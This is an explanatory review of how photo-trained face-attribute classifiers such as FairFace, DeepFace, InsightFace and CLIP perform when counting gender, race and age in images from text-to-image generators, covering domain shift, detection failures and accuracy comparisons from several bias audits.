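# How face-attribute classifiers trained on photographs perform on generated images

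## How photo-trained classifiers came to label generated faces

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. When the prompt mentions a person without describing them, the picture still shows someone of an apparent gender, race and age. Researchers audit generators by producing many such pictures and counting how often each gender, race and age group appears. Some pay people to label the faces, but many use a face-attribute classifier, a model that assigns a face image a label such as "woman", "Black" or "over 60". Most commonly used classifiers were trained on photographs of real people.

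In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight generators in this way. Their baseline prompt asked for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person and named no gender, race or age. They collected 1,000 faces per generator with this prompt and another 1,000 for each of six emotions, for a total of 56,000. A detector located the face in each image, and the researchers generated a replacement for any image in which it found none. The classifier FairFace then labelled every face with a gender, a race and an age group, and the researchers compared the share of each label with United Nations population figures for 2024. The world's population was 49.7% female, but FairFace labelled 17.2% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 95.1% of those from SANA 1.5 as female.

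One of the measures Wei and colleagues used to express such a gap as a single number is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the generated and target shares. With only two groups, this equals the difference in the female share, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.325.

The 17.2% is a measured share (p̂), the fraction of images that the classifier labels female. The purpose of an audit is to estimate the true share (p*), the fraction that depict women. The two are equal only when the classifier makes no mistakes or when its mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

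### The tools and the photographs behind them

Researchers were using software to count people in pictures before image generation existed. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) describe social scientists who used off-the-shelf software to infer the demographics of social media users from their photographs, and warn that a classifier with uneven accuracy would over- or underestimate particular groups in such studies. Existing collections of training photographs consisted mostly of White faces, so they built a more balanced collection of 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, covering seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino). Three crowd workers judged the gender, race and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two of them agreed. The classifier that auditors call FairFace is a neural network trained on these photographs.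 On other collections of photographs, its accuracy for gender differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White faces. Wei and colleagues say they chose it partly for its low disparity between groups.

DeepFace, a free Python library, returns age, gender, race and emotion from a single line of code. Its gender and age models were trained on portraits from Wikipedia, according to the library's tutorial, *Apparent Age and Gender Prediction in Keras* (2019). Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (*IMDB-WIKI*) gathered those portraits as part of a larger collection by crawling Wikipedia and the film site IMDb, and took each person's gender and date of birth from the accompanying profile. The tutorial's cleaning script drops every record with an age above 100; according to a comment in the code, some of these are paintings. According to *Race and Ethnicity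 Prediction in Keras*, the race model was trained only on the FairFace photographs, with the two Asian groups merged to leave six labels, and it labelled 68% of held-out photographs correctly.

InsightFace is a face-recognition toolkit that also returns an age and a male or female label, but not race. Its developers credit large photograph collections such as CelebA, IMDB-WIKI and AgeDB with making this kind of attribute prediction reliable.

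CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, learned from images paired with text, and it places pictures and sentences in one numerical space. Unlike the other tools' training images, CLIP's were not confined to photographs of faces. To classify a face, the auditor writes a description for each group, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and picks the one closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled faces for the task. The auditor can choose any groups, but CLIP may not separate them well. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which eight used zero-shot CLIP, three used FairFace and one used DeepFace.

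Researchers use classifiers on generated faces mainly because they can label large numbers of images. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024; published in Scientific Reports in 2025), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki generated 10,000 images of "a person" with Stable Diffusion XL and found that 65% of the faces were male, 47% were White and 3% were Asian. They then generated 10,000 images for each of 32 professions. Few research groups could pay people to label 320,000 pictures. Researchers studying race have a further reason to use open research models, because most commercial providers had withdrawn their race classifiers by 2019, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo.

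AlDahoul and colleagues trained their own classifier on the FairFace photographs. Their classifier, the FairFace classifier and DeepFace's race model therefore share the same pictures and crowd judgements. If all three agree on the racial make-up of a generator's output, that is weaker confirmation than three independent counts would be.

Classifiers also serve as the yardstick for methods that try to make generators fairer. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, proposed a way to strip gender and race information from a prompt's numerical representation before the generator draws the image. They tested it on prompts naming professions, with twelve images per prompt, and had DeepFace count the groups. Their fairness score is

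1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k)),

where pᵢ is the share of group i and k the number of groups. It is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. For two groups it reduces to twice the share of the smaller group, so a batch with three women and nine men scores 0.5. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.167 for gender and FairImagen 0.56. DeepFace's labels entered before the final test as well, because Fu and colleagues tuned every method they compared to maximise an average of this score and two measures of image quality and prompt match. Their list of limitations mentions binary gender and coarse race categories. It does not mention DeepFace's error rate.

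### Per-group accuracy and the confusion matrix

Auditors who use a classifier to count faces need to know which faces it gets wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. A confusion matrix shows how often the classifier gives each possible label to faces with each true label. The matrix below, from DeepFace's tutorial, shows the results of its gender model on Wikipedia portraits not used in training.

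| True label | Labelled woman | Labelled man | Total | Per-group accuracy (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1,873 | 98 | 1,971 | 95.0% |
| Man | 72 | 4,604 | 4,676 | 98.5% |

Per-group accuracy is the share of images truly in a group that the classifier assigns to it. For DeepFace, it is 0.950 for women (α1) and 0.985 for men (α0). The advertised overall accuracy of 97.4% is closer to the men's figure because men make up 70% of the test portraits.

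Kärkkäinen and Joo call a classifier balanced when its accuracy is the same in every group. They measure imbalance as the largest value of log(αⱼ/αₖ) over all pairs of groups, where αⱼ is the accuracy in group j. A perfectly balanced classifier scores zero, and the accuracies in the table give about 0.035, a small disparity.

In this test, the classifier labeled 98 women as men and 72 men as women. These errors nearly cancel out, so it reports 29.3% women when the true share is 29.7%. The confusion matrix is even more useful with more than two groups, because it shows which group the classifier assigned to each misclassified face. Labeling a Latino face White, for example, inflates a different count than labeling it Middle Eastern.

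### Three ways generated faces can depart from photographs

All of these numbers come from photographs. Whether they hold for generated faces depends on domain shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is applied to. The term covers three different problems.

Generated skin can be unnaturally smooth, and a drawn face has lines instead of shading. A viewer still sees a woman, but the pixels no longer resemble those in the photographs the classifier was trained on. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the images change but their correct labels don't. Its effect on accuracy is hard to predict from the photographs alone, and it may affect one group more than another.

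The proportions of the groups may differ between the test photographs and the generated images, which is called label shift. Women make up 30% of the Wikipedia test portraits, while FairFace labels 17% of one generator's faces and 95% of another's as women. If the generated women and men each look just as they do in the portraits, the classifier's accuracy on each group stays the same, but its estimate of the share of women can still be wrong. At the rates in the table, it would label about 950 of 1,000 women and 15 of 1,000 men as women, giving a share of 48.3% when the true share is 50%. That is an error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on the portraits.

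Finally, the link between appearance and label may differ, which is known as concept shift. In photographs, a certain jaw, brow or eyelash indicates "man" or "woman" fairly reliably. A cartoonist may give every character large eyes and long lashes and mark the women with a ribbon or a dress, which is lost when the software crops the picture to the face. The remaining cues then mean something different than they do in a photograph, or nothing definite. Photorealistic images can have this problem too. Fu and colleagues found that removing gender information from a prompt could leave faces overly neutral, such as a man who appears feminine. A method for making a generator fairer can therefore make its faces harder to label. Fu and colleagues added noise to the prompt representation to bring back features such as beards.

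These problems often occur together, and can do so even when a classifier is moved from one set of photographs to another. DeepFace's age model was off by an average of 4.65 years on held-out Wikipedia portraits and 7.89 years on 1,079 photographs from an age-guessing competition. Both the pictures and the meaning of the age label had changed. The portraits were labeled with ages calculated from dates of birth, and the competition photographs with ages guessed by viewers. The two error figures alone can't show how much of the extra error came from each change.

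An auditor can correct for changed group proportions with arithmetic if the per-group accuracies are known and still hold. If the generated faces look different from the photographs, the auditor needs to measure those accuracies again on generated faces. If the cues have changed meaning, new measurements help only after someone has decided whose reading of the face to use as the reference.

### What "correct" means for a face that belongs to nobody

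The true gender label for a photograph of a real person could be at least three things: the gender the person would state, the gender on record, or the gender viewers perceive. FairFace's labels are viewers' judgements, while the Wikipedia portraits used to train DeepFace's gender model are labelled with the gender in the person's profile. The two kinds of label will match for most photographs, but the models learned to predict slightly different things. DeepFace combines both kinds, since its race labels come from FairFace.

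A generated face has no person behind it, so its gender, race or age can't be checked against a self-description or a record. Classifiers can only be judged on perceived attributes, meaning those that viewers read from the face. Wei and colleagues speak of male-coded and female-coded faces, and AlDahoul and colleagues state that their classifier predicts perceived, not identified, gender and race. Perceived attributes also suit audits, which are meant to measure what a generator shows to the people who look at its pictures, and those pictures seem to affect them. In a preregistered survey experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues found that inclusive sets of generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases and that non-inclusive sets increased them, whether or not the faces were labeled as AI-generated.

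Researchers often use prompt labels, which take less work to collect than human labels. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace on 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion and counted a classification as correct when it matched the gender word in the prompt. Human labels, from people who looked at the image, come closer to perception, and they can differ from prompt labels when a generator draws something other than what the prompt asked for.

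People do not always perceive the same face in the same way. When all three of FairFace's crowd workers gave different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three more, and discarded it if those three did not agree either. This is sensible for a training set, but it removes the faces that viewers found hardest to classify. FairFace's accuracy therefore describes faces on which people mostly agree, whereas a generator's output is not filtered in this way.

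### What the categories leave out

FairFace, DeepFace and InsightFace have only two gender labels, so an audit that uses them counts every face as a man or a woman and will report that a generator depicts no non-binary people. Most researchers have accepted this limit. Wan and colleagues found that 6 of the 36 papers they reviewed went beyond two genders. CLIP would accept a third description, but this would not solve the problem, because no fixed appearance corresponds to being non-binary. A binary count is better read as a measure of how often a generator draws faces with masculine or feminine features.

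Race categories pose a different problem because they vary from one study to the next. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US census categories. They treated Latino as a race, although many regard it as an ethnicity, split off several groups they thought looked distinct, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. They considered using skin colour instead but rejected it, arguing that lighting changes it and that it cannot distinguish East Asian from White faces. People of mixed ancestry get a single label, like everyone else. Doh and colleagues use three groups and describe race as a social construct that they adopt to study how models treat it.

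Audits can categorize the same face differently, which affects how their results compare. FairFace has a label for a generated face that most viewers would call Indian. Fu and colleagues, who use DeepFace, list five groups for their race score, and none is Indian. Wei and colleagues place the face under "Others", together with Latino and Middle Eastern faces. They had reason to merge these groups. FairFace did markedly worse on Indian and Latino faces in a set of reference photographs, and 19 human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Merging makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that a generator could replace all its Latino faces with Indian ones and get the same score.

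## Images with no readable face: detection, cropping and discarding

A face-attribute classifier is designed for close, upright pictures of a single face. A generated image may instead show a nurse on a ward, so audit software first runs a face detector, a separate model that searches the image and returns a box around each face it finds. The software then usually rotates the face until the eyes are level, crops the image to the box and resizes the crop. The classifier then assigns a gender, race or age to the crop. If the detector finds no face, the classifier has no crop to label.

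Common face detectors, like the classifiers, were trained on photographs, and some miss more faces than others. DeepFace offers twenty detectors. The default, OpenCV, is fast, but the DeepFace documentation recommends the slower RetinaFace or MTCNN when accuracy matters. Two audits that both report using DeepFace may therefore have excluded different images because they used different detectors.

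*NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of whether generators memorise the faces of named people, ran the face detector from the software library dlib on both real and generated images. The detector, which recognises a face by its pattern of edges, found a face in every real photograph and failed on fewer than 1.8% of generated images. When the prompt contained an altered name, it failed on 5.6% to 6.6% of images from Stable Diffusion XL models, probably because fictional and obscure names produce less face-like images.

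Prompt wording can prevent most face-detection failures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) asked Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 for "photorealistic" pictures, and its detector found a face in all 3,200. The prompt in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 generators, asks for people facing the camera with their "full face visible". Such instructions make the images easier to label, but they limit the audit to portraits, and someone who types only "a nurse" may get a different mix of people.

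### What auditors do when detection fails

Auditors can replace any image in which the detector finds no face, as Wei and colleagues did when using dlib. This kept each of their samples at 1,000 faces, but such a sample covers only people whose faces the detector could find. Readers also can't judge how much was left out unless the auditors publish the number of replacements, as Wei and colleagues did.

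Another option is to count the image as "unknown", but then one has to decide whether percentages should include the unknowns in the total. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels, including "unclear", to describe the people in a large collection of web images. More than half of the people got no race label. People labelled white made up about 28% of everyone in the collection but more than half of those with a race label. Applying the second figure to the whole collection assumes that the unlabelled people have the same racial make-up as the labelled ones.

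Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, detected whole people rather than faces. They cropped the image to each person and used a model that takes both images and text to label the crop "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". This can keep a person whose face is hidden but whose hair or clothes suggest a gender. They removed images with no person, no recognisable gender, or both men and women, and dropped a prompt for a generator if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. This left 2,293,295 of 3,217,000 images, or 71%. Losses varied by subject. The generator Flux kept 574 of 575 prompts about occupations, but only 395 of 500 that paired a person with an object. The study's averages therefore lean towards prompts that put a person at the centre of the picture.

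The riskiest option is to classify the image anyway. By default, DeepFace stops with an error when it finds no face, and the error message suggests setting enforce_detection to False. With that setting, the software treats the entire picture as the face and passes it on with a detection confidence of zero. In DeepFace's own tests, a black square raises an error by default but yields a numerical face representation when the option is off. The gender model has only two labels, so it will label a landscape or the back of a head as a man or a woman. An auditor can catch these cases by checking for a detection confidence of zero.

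Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used this setting on 8,100 images of people in 20 occupations, including surgeons and firefighters, and report that a face was detected in every image. Their description of the method doesn't mention the confidence value. Unless they checked it, the absence of errors isn't evidence that every image had a detectable face, because the setting suppresses those errors.

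A perfect detection rate would also be surprising given the results of *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied two of the same generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, along with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two annotators labelled 6,000 images made with prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a cleaner". They could not assign a gender to 12.48% of the images because these showed several people, nobody, or a face that was blurred or out of view.

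Lyu and colleagues then compared ways of removing these images. One existing method, CLIP-Prob, keeps an image only if CLIP is at least 90% confident of the gender. It discarded 80.9% of the images that the annotators had found clear, and it overstated the gender bias of Dreamlike by 26.95%. Part of the overstatement may come from having fewer images per prompt. The bias score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divided by their total and averaged over prompts. A generator that draws men and women with equal probability will score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt, because chance rarely gives exactly ten of each, and about 0.38 with only four images left.

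Filters based on face detection did better. Lyu and colleagues built one that removes images with no clear face or with several faces, then uses CLIP to classify gender in the rest. It caught 82.91% of the unreadable images, and its bias scores differed from those based on human labels by only 0.47% to 1.23%. For gender counts, it seems safer to filter on whether a face is visible than on the classifier's confidence. Filtering on confidence also favours faces with strongly masculine or feminine features and removes androgynous faces that an auditor might want to count.

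### Rejection rates for eight generators

The rejection rate is the share of generated images that an auditor discards because the detector found no face. Wei and colleagues give it for every combination of generator and prompt, in per cent:

| Generator | Neutral | Happy | Surprised | Sad | Disgusted | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
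| Proteus V0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 20.7 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Kolors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Wan2.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 29.1 |

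The average rejection rate is about 2%, and 53 of the 56 combinations of generator and emotion lose less than 6% of their images. "Fearful" images from Wan2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium account for 45% of all rejections. Wei and colleagues explain that several generators often draw a frightened person with both hands over the face. Their figures contradict their statement that fear has the highest rejection rate in every model. Proteus, SANA and Kolors have their highest rejection rates for "angry", and FLUX-Schnell loses equal shares of its "angry" and "fearful" images.

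Besides covered faces, Wei and colleagues' examples of rejected images include distorted and unrealistic faces, and they state that cartoon-like outputs fail detection and so never reach FairFace. The rejection rates don't separate these causes. If a generator produced drawings for some prompts, and women appeared more often in the drawings than in the photorealistic images, the audit would miss the women in the drawings and the table would show only a slightly higher rejection rate.

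### How far the discarded images can move a result

Suppose an auditor discards 29% of the images, roughly Wan2.1's rate for "fearful", and the classifier labels 60% of the rest as male. Assume for now that these labels are correct and that every discarded image also depicts either a man or a woman. Let r be the rejection rate, s the male share among the retained images and x the unknown male share among the discarded ones. The true male share is

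p* = (1 − r)s + rx = 0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29x = 0.426 + 0.29x.

The true share of men is about 43% if all the discarded images show women, and about 72% if they all show men. This range is as wide as the rejection rate, and generating more images does not shrink it. The auditor can't conclude that most of the people are men without knowing that men appear in at least 26% of the discarded images.

The discarded images may not resemble the rest. In *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018), commercial detectors missed simulated faces with darker skin more often than lighter ones, and older faces somewhat more often than younger ones. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) found darker skin among the missed faces in images from a GAN, an earlier type of generator. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured error rates of 9.7% for darker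 skin and 8.5% for lighter skin on artificially degraded photographs of real people. These tests used commercial detectors of their time, so the size of the gaps may differ with dlib and current generators. The generator can also cause a difference, for example if it draws frightened women with their hands over their faces more often than frightened men.

An auditor can narrow the range by having people label a random sample of the discarded images. If they label 100 and find 50 men, the male share of the discarded images is about 50%, give or take 10 percentage points. The male share of all the images is then about 57%, give or take 3 points. People won't be able to read some of the discarded images either, and those have no perceived gender. If they account for 9 of the 29 percentage points discarded, the male share among readable images lies between 47% and 69%. If people can't read any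 of the discarded images, that share is 60%.

The auditor can also measure the rejection rate separately for each gender, by generating images with prompts such as "a fearful woman" and "a fearful man". Suppose the detector fails on 40% of the women and 20% of the men. If men make up 60% of the retained images, then they made up 53% of all the generated images, and the detector rejected 29% of images overall. This method needs no human labels, but it assumes that naming a gender in the prompt doesn't change how often faces are covered.

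The same reasoning can show when discarding does not matter. Averaged over Wei and colleagues' eight generators, FairFace labelled about 58% of the neutral faces and 73% of the fearful ones as male. The average rejection rates were 0.4% for neutral images and 7.5% for fearful ones. Even if every discarded fearful image showed a woman and every discarded neutral image a man, the male share would still be nearly 8 percentage points higher for fearful faces. Their finding that generators draw more men when the face is fearful therefore holds on average even in the worst case. For Wan2.1 alone, the discarded images could hide or create a much larger shift.

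### Deformed and greyscale faces

Some deformed faces pass detection. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) found this while testing their Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework on Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model. The framework scores a generator's diversity, inclusiveness and image quality using human or automatic labels, and they wanted an automatic way to recognise deformed faces. They tried YOLOv8, a general object detector, but its confidence that an image contained a person was always high, even when the face was deformed. A high-confidence detection therefore doesn't guarantee a well-formed face. YOLOv8 was detecting people rather than faces, however, so the result doesn't show that dlib would accept the same images. Yamani and Baslyman also trained a quality classifier on 1,350 hand-labelled images, but it performed poorly on new ones.

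To measure racial diversity, Yamani and Baslyman used DeepFace to label 570 images of people in six occupations, then corrected the labels by hand. They could not assign a race to 38 images because the face was missing or the image quality was too poor. DeepFace had labelled 18 of these as White, which was already the largest group, and spread the rest almost evenly across the other races.

Correcting DeepFace's labels changed the overall score only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. The score is one minus the total variation distance from equal racial shares. The changes were larger for individual occupations, with the score falling from 0.67 to 0.62 for bakers and rising from 0.70 to 0.76 for cashiers. These changes reflect corrections to ordinary labelling mistakes as well as to unreadable images. The annotator may also have missed some errors, because they started from DeepFace's labels.

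Yamani and Baslyman also report that DeepFace had trouble with race in greyscale images, though they give no error rate. A detector that relies on edges can find a grey face as easily as a coloured one, so the rejection rate doesn't reveal this problem. Auditors could measure it by converting colour images to grey and counting which race labels change. There is no similarly simple test for deformed faces, and the newer figures from Lyu and colleagues don't help because they group blurred faces with images that show nobody or several people.

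Tests of classifier accuracy often leave out the difficult images too. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on generated groups of two to four people, and kept an image only if a detector found exactly the number of faces specified in the prompt. This removed blank images, images with the wrong number of people, and groups in which one person had turned away or covered their face. The accuracy figures for the remaining 1,832 faces therefore apply only to images in which the detector could find everyone.

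## Accuracy on photorealistic generated faces

Classifiers trained on photographs usually label gender about as accurately on clear, realistic generated faces as on photographed ones. Race labels remain accurate when the groups are few and broad. Age labels are often wrong for both kinds of image. The best evidence comes from researchers who ran the same classifier on both, because accuracy on generated faces alone can't show whether the classifier does worse on them than on photographs.

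### Faces from generators trained on celebrity photographs

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) presents an early comparison of classifiers on generated faces. Nobody had collected generated faces with reliable labels, so the researchers built a dataset called GenData. It contains about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Crowd workers labelled each face by gender and, for the GAN faces, by whether the hair was black.

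Teo and colleagues trained four standard image-recognition networks to classify gender, then measured their accuracy on photographs and on the GAN faces. Each cell gives the percentage of women labelled correctly, then the percentage of men.

| Classifier | Photographs | StyleGAN2 faces | StyleSwin faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7 / 98.3 | 94.0 / 98.4 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2 / 97.6 | 92.8 / 98.2 | 94.4 / 98.1 |
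| MobileNetV2 | 93.8 / 97.5 | 94.8 / 98.5 | 95.6 / 97.7 |
| VGG-16 | 80.1 / 91.9 | 81.5 / 92.2 | 80.4 / 92.4 |

No figure differed by more than two percentage points between photographs and generated faces, and 13 of the 16 were higher on the generated faces. The results for black hair were just as stable. Weaknesses also carried over, with VGG-16 mislabelling about one woman in five in all three sets.

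ResNet-18 mislabelled 1.7% of the men in the photographs and 3.4% of the men in the StyleSwin images, so its error rate for men doubled even though its accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points. The StyleSwin images included roughly 3,000 men, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These two GANs were an easy test, however, because they and the classifiers were all trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs. A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network cannot reliably distinguish from the training photographs, so its faces resemble the ones the classifiers were trained on. FairFace and the text-to-image generators that auditors use it on do not share a training set in this way.

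The Stable Diffusion images are closer to what an auditor would work with. Teo and colleagues labelled them with CLIP, which had not been trained specifically on CelebA-HQ. CLIP was right for 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in the CelebA-HQ photographs, and for 99% to 100% of women and 97% to 98% of men in the generated images, depending on which of five neutral prompts was used. The generated figures are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only about 100 faces per gender for each prompt. That is too few to conclude much from one prompt, but nearly identical results across five make a large drop in accuracy unlikely. The prompts all asked for a photo of a face, so the test covers only portraits.

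### Three classifiers on photographs and on eight newer generators

Wei and colleagues made a broader comparison to support their choice of FairFace. They used each of their eight generators, released between 2023 and 2025, to produce 100 faces for every combination of two genders, five races and five age groups. A typical prompt was "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female". They ran DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace on the 40,000 faces and counted a label as correct when it matched the prompt.

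The three classifiers were also tested on four collections of photographs. FACES, FG-NET and APPA-REAL were used for age, and the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of adults, was used for gender and race. The table gives the percentage of faces each classifier labelled correctly.

| Images | Attribute | Faces | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | Gender | 739 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 97.0 |
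| **Generated** | Gender | 40,000 | 81.3 | 77.5 | 99.2 |
| Chicago Face Database | Race, five groups | 739 | 70.0 | – | 86.6 |
| **Generated** | Race, five groups | 40,000 | 75.8 | – | 78.9 |
| Chicago Face Database | Race, four groups | 739 | 79.7 | – | 90.0 |
| **Generated** | Race, four groups | 40,000 | 80.2 | – | 87.9 |
| FACES | Age, five groups | 2,052 | 56.6 | 51.8 | 71.8 |
| FG-NET | Age, five groups | 1,002 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 86.2 |
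| APPA-REAL | Age, five groups | 7,591 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 73.2 |
| **Generated** | Age, five groups | 40,000 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 70.7 |

For gender, FairFace did slightly better on the generated faces than on the photographs, and DeepFace did about the same. InsightFace lost nine percentage points, but age differences between the two sets may explain most of that loss. The photographs show adults, while two-fifths of the generated faces depict children or teenagers, whose gender is often harder to read from the face. InsightFace would have lost the same nine points, scoring 77.5%, if it had done as well on generated adults as on photographed ones but had labelled only 64% of the under-20s correctly. Wei and colleagues do not split the gender results by age, so we can't check this explanation from their table.

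The race results depend on the categories used. With five groups (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino), FairFace's accuracy fell from 86.6% on photographs to 78.9% on generated faces. With Indian and Latino merged, it fell by only two points. Merging raised FairFace's accuracy on the generated set by nine points. Indian and Latino faces make up two-fifths of that set, so merging turned the labels of about 22% of them from wrong to right. DeepFace's accuracy with five groups was almost six points higher on generated faces than on photographs. The generated set has equal numbers from each race, unlike most photograph collections, so part of any change in overall accuracy could come from the different racial mix.

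FairFace put 70.7% of generated faces in the right age group, just below its lowest accuracy on any set of photographs. (Wei and colleagues' text gives its accuracy on FACES as about 86%, but their table lists that figure for FG-NET.) Nearly all of FairFace's errors on generated faces were between neighbouring age groups. DeepFace and InsightFace were each right for under 40% of generated faces, where random guessing would get 20%. Both also did very badly on FG-NET, which includes children, so the many young faces in the generated set probably explain much of their poor accuracy on it.

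DeepFace's gender model was right for 97.4% of the Wikipedia portraits in its tutorial but only 81.5% of the Chicago portraits. This 16-point gap between two sets of photographs is larger than any change in gender accuracy between photographs and generated faces in the table. A good score on one set of photographs is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier will be accurate on another set of images, generated or not.

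The choice of classifier affected accuracy more than the switch from photographs to generated images did, at least for gender and age. On the generated faces, FairFace beat DeepFace by 18 points for gender and InsightFace by 31 points for age. For race with five groups, FairFace led DeepFace by only three points. An auditor therefore has a strong reason to prefer FairFace for counting women but would gain little from using it to count Latino or Indian faces.

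### When the generator draws something ambiguous

A classifier can also be marked wrong because the generator did not clearly draw what the prompt described. Wei and colleagues inspected their test images and found that teenagers and young adults were often indistinguishable. Kolors, SANA and FLUX tended to make middle-aged people look older, while Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 tended to make them look younger. In images from Hunyuan-DiT and Stable Diffusion 3.5, faces meant to be Indian closely resembled Latino ones.

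Wei and colleagues conclude that the misclassifications come largely from ambiguous images rather than FairFace's limitations. This is plausible for age, but they did not ask people to judge the ages of the faces. If a face generated from a "teenager" prompt looks 25 to viewers, FairFace's label of 20–39 correctly describes its apparent age, and the prompt label is wrong. Scoring against prompt labels counts this as an error, along with real mistakes where viewers would see a teenager, so 70.7% could understate how well FairFace reads apparent age.

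The same difficulty arose in a test of attractiveness classifiers. The test combined four networks into one scorer and had each generator draw 50 "very attractive" and 50 "plain-looking" people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scorer rated the attractive group 51 points higher for Qwen-Image but only 8 points higher for Wan2.1. The scores alone don't show whether the scorer works poorly on Wan2.1's images or Wan2.1 draws attractive people even when the prompt asks for plain ones.

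The network that did best on photographs was less dependable on generated images than at least one other network. It labelled 65 of 78 held-out photographs correctly, one or two more than the next-best networks, but its average score for the "plain-looking" people from Kolors was one point higher than for the "very attractive" ones. Both differences are small enough that they may be due to chance, so the lead on photographs would be a poor basis for choosing a classifier to run on thousands of generated faces.

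### Single portraits and groups

Two further tests used only generated faces, so they can't directly show a drop in accuracy from photographs, but they do show how the type of scene and the list of categories affect accuracy. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) used FLUX.1 to generate portraits for 12 combinations of gender and race, apparently 100 for each. They cropped the faces, compared three classifiers on them, and then used one to measure the effect of their method for diversifying a generator's output.

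In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, the same researchers later tested images of groups of two to four people from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Everyone in a picture had the same gender and race, as in "a group of three Black women", so the prompt supplied a label for every face. After the researchers removed every image with the wrong number of detected faces, 1,832 faces remained. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in both tests.

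| Classifier | Gender, portraits | Gender, groups | Race, portraits (six categories) | Race, groups (four categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 100 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| CLIP | 100 | 99.9 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
| DeepFace | 95.7 | 92.7 | 88.4 | 87.7 |

FairFace and CLIP made almost no gender errors in either test. DeepFace was three percentage points less accurate on the groups than on the portraits. This may be because faces in a group are usually smaller and may be turned to the side, but the second test also added another generator, which may have contributed. DeepFace's gender accuracy is far above the 81.3% that Wei and colleagues measured. They included children and six other generators, which could explain part of the difference.

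The race results again show the effect of the categories. The portraits included Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, whom FairFace often labelled Indian, so Sambandham and Schön dropped both groups from their later work. CLIP then gained more than ten points, although the change of scene and the added generator could also have contributed. Leaving out two confusing descriptions removes two possible wrong answers for CLIP, but it also means that CLIP will label a Middle Eastern face as White, Black, Asian or Indian without any sign of a problem.

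FairFace and DeepFace kept their full sets of labels in the group test. FairFace assigned 2.5% of the faces to a race the researchers were not using, and DeepFace 7.5%. The researchers recorded these as abstentions but do not say whether the accuracy figures count them as errors. If they are not counted as errors, FairFace labelled 93.3% of all the faces correctly and DeepFace 81.1%, and CLIP was the most accurate of the three.

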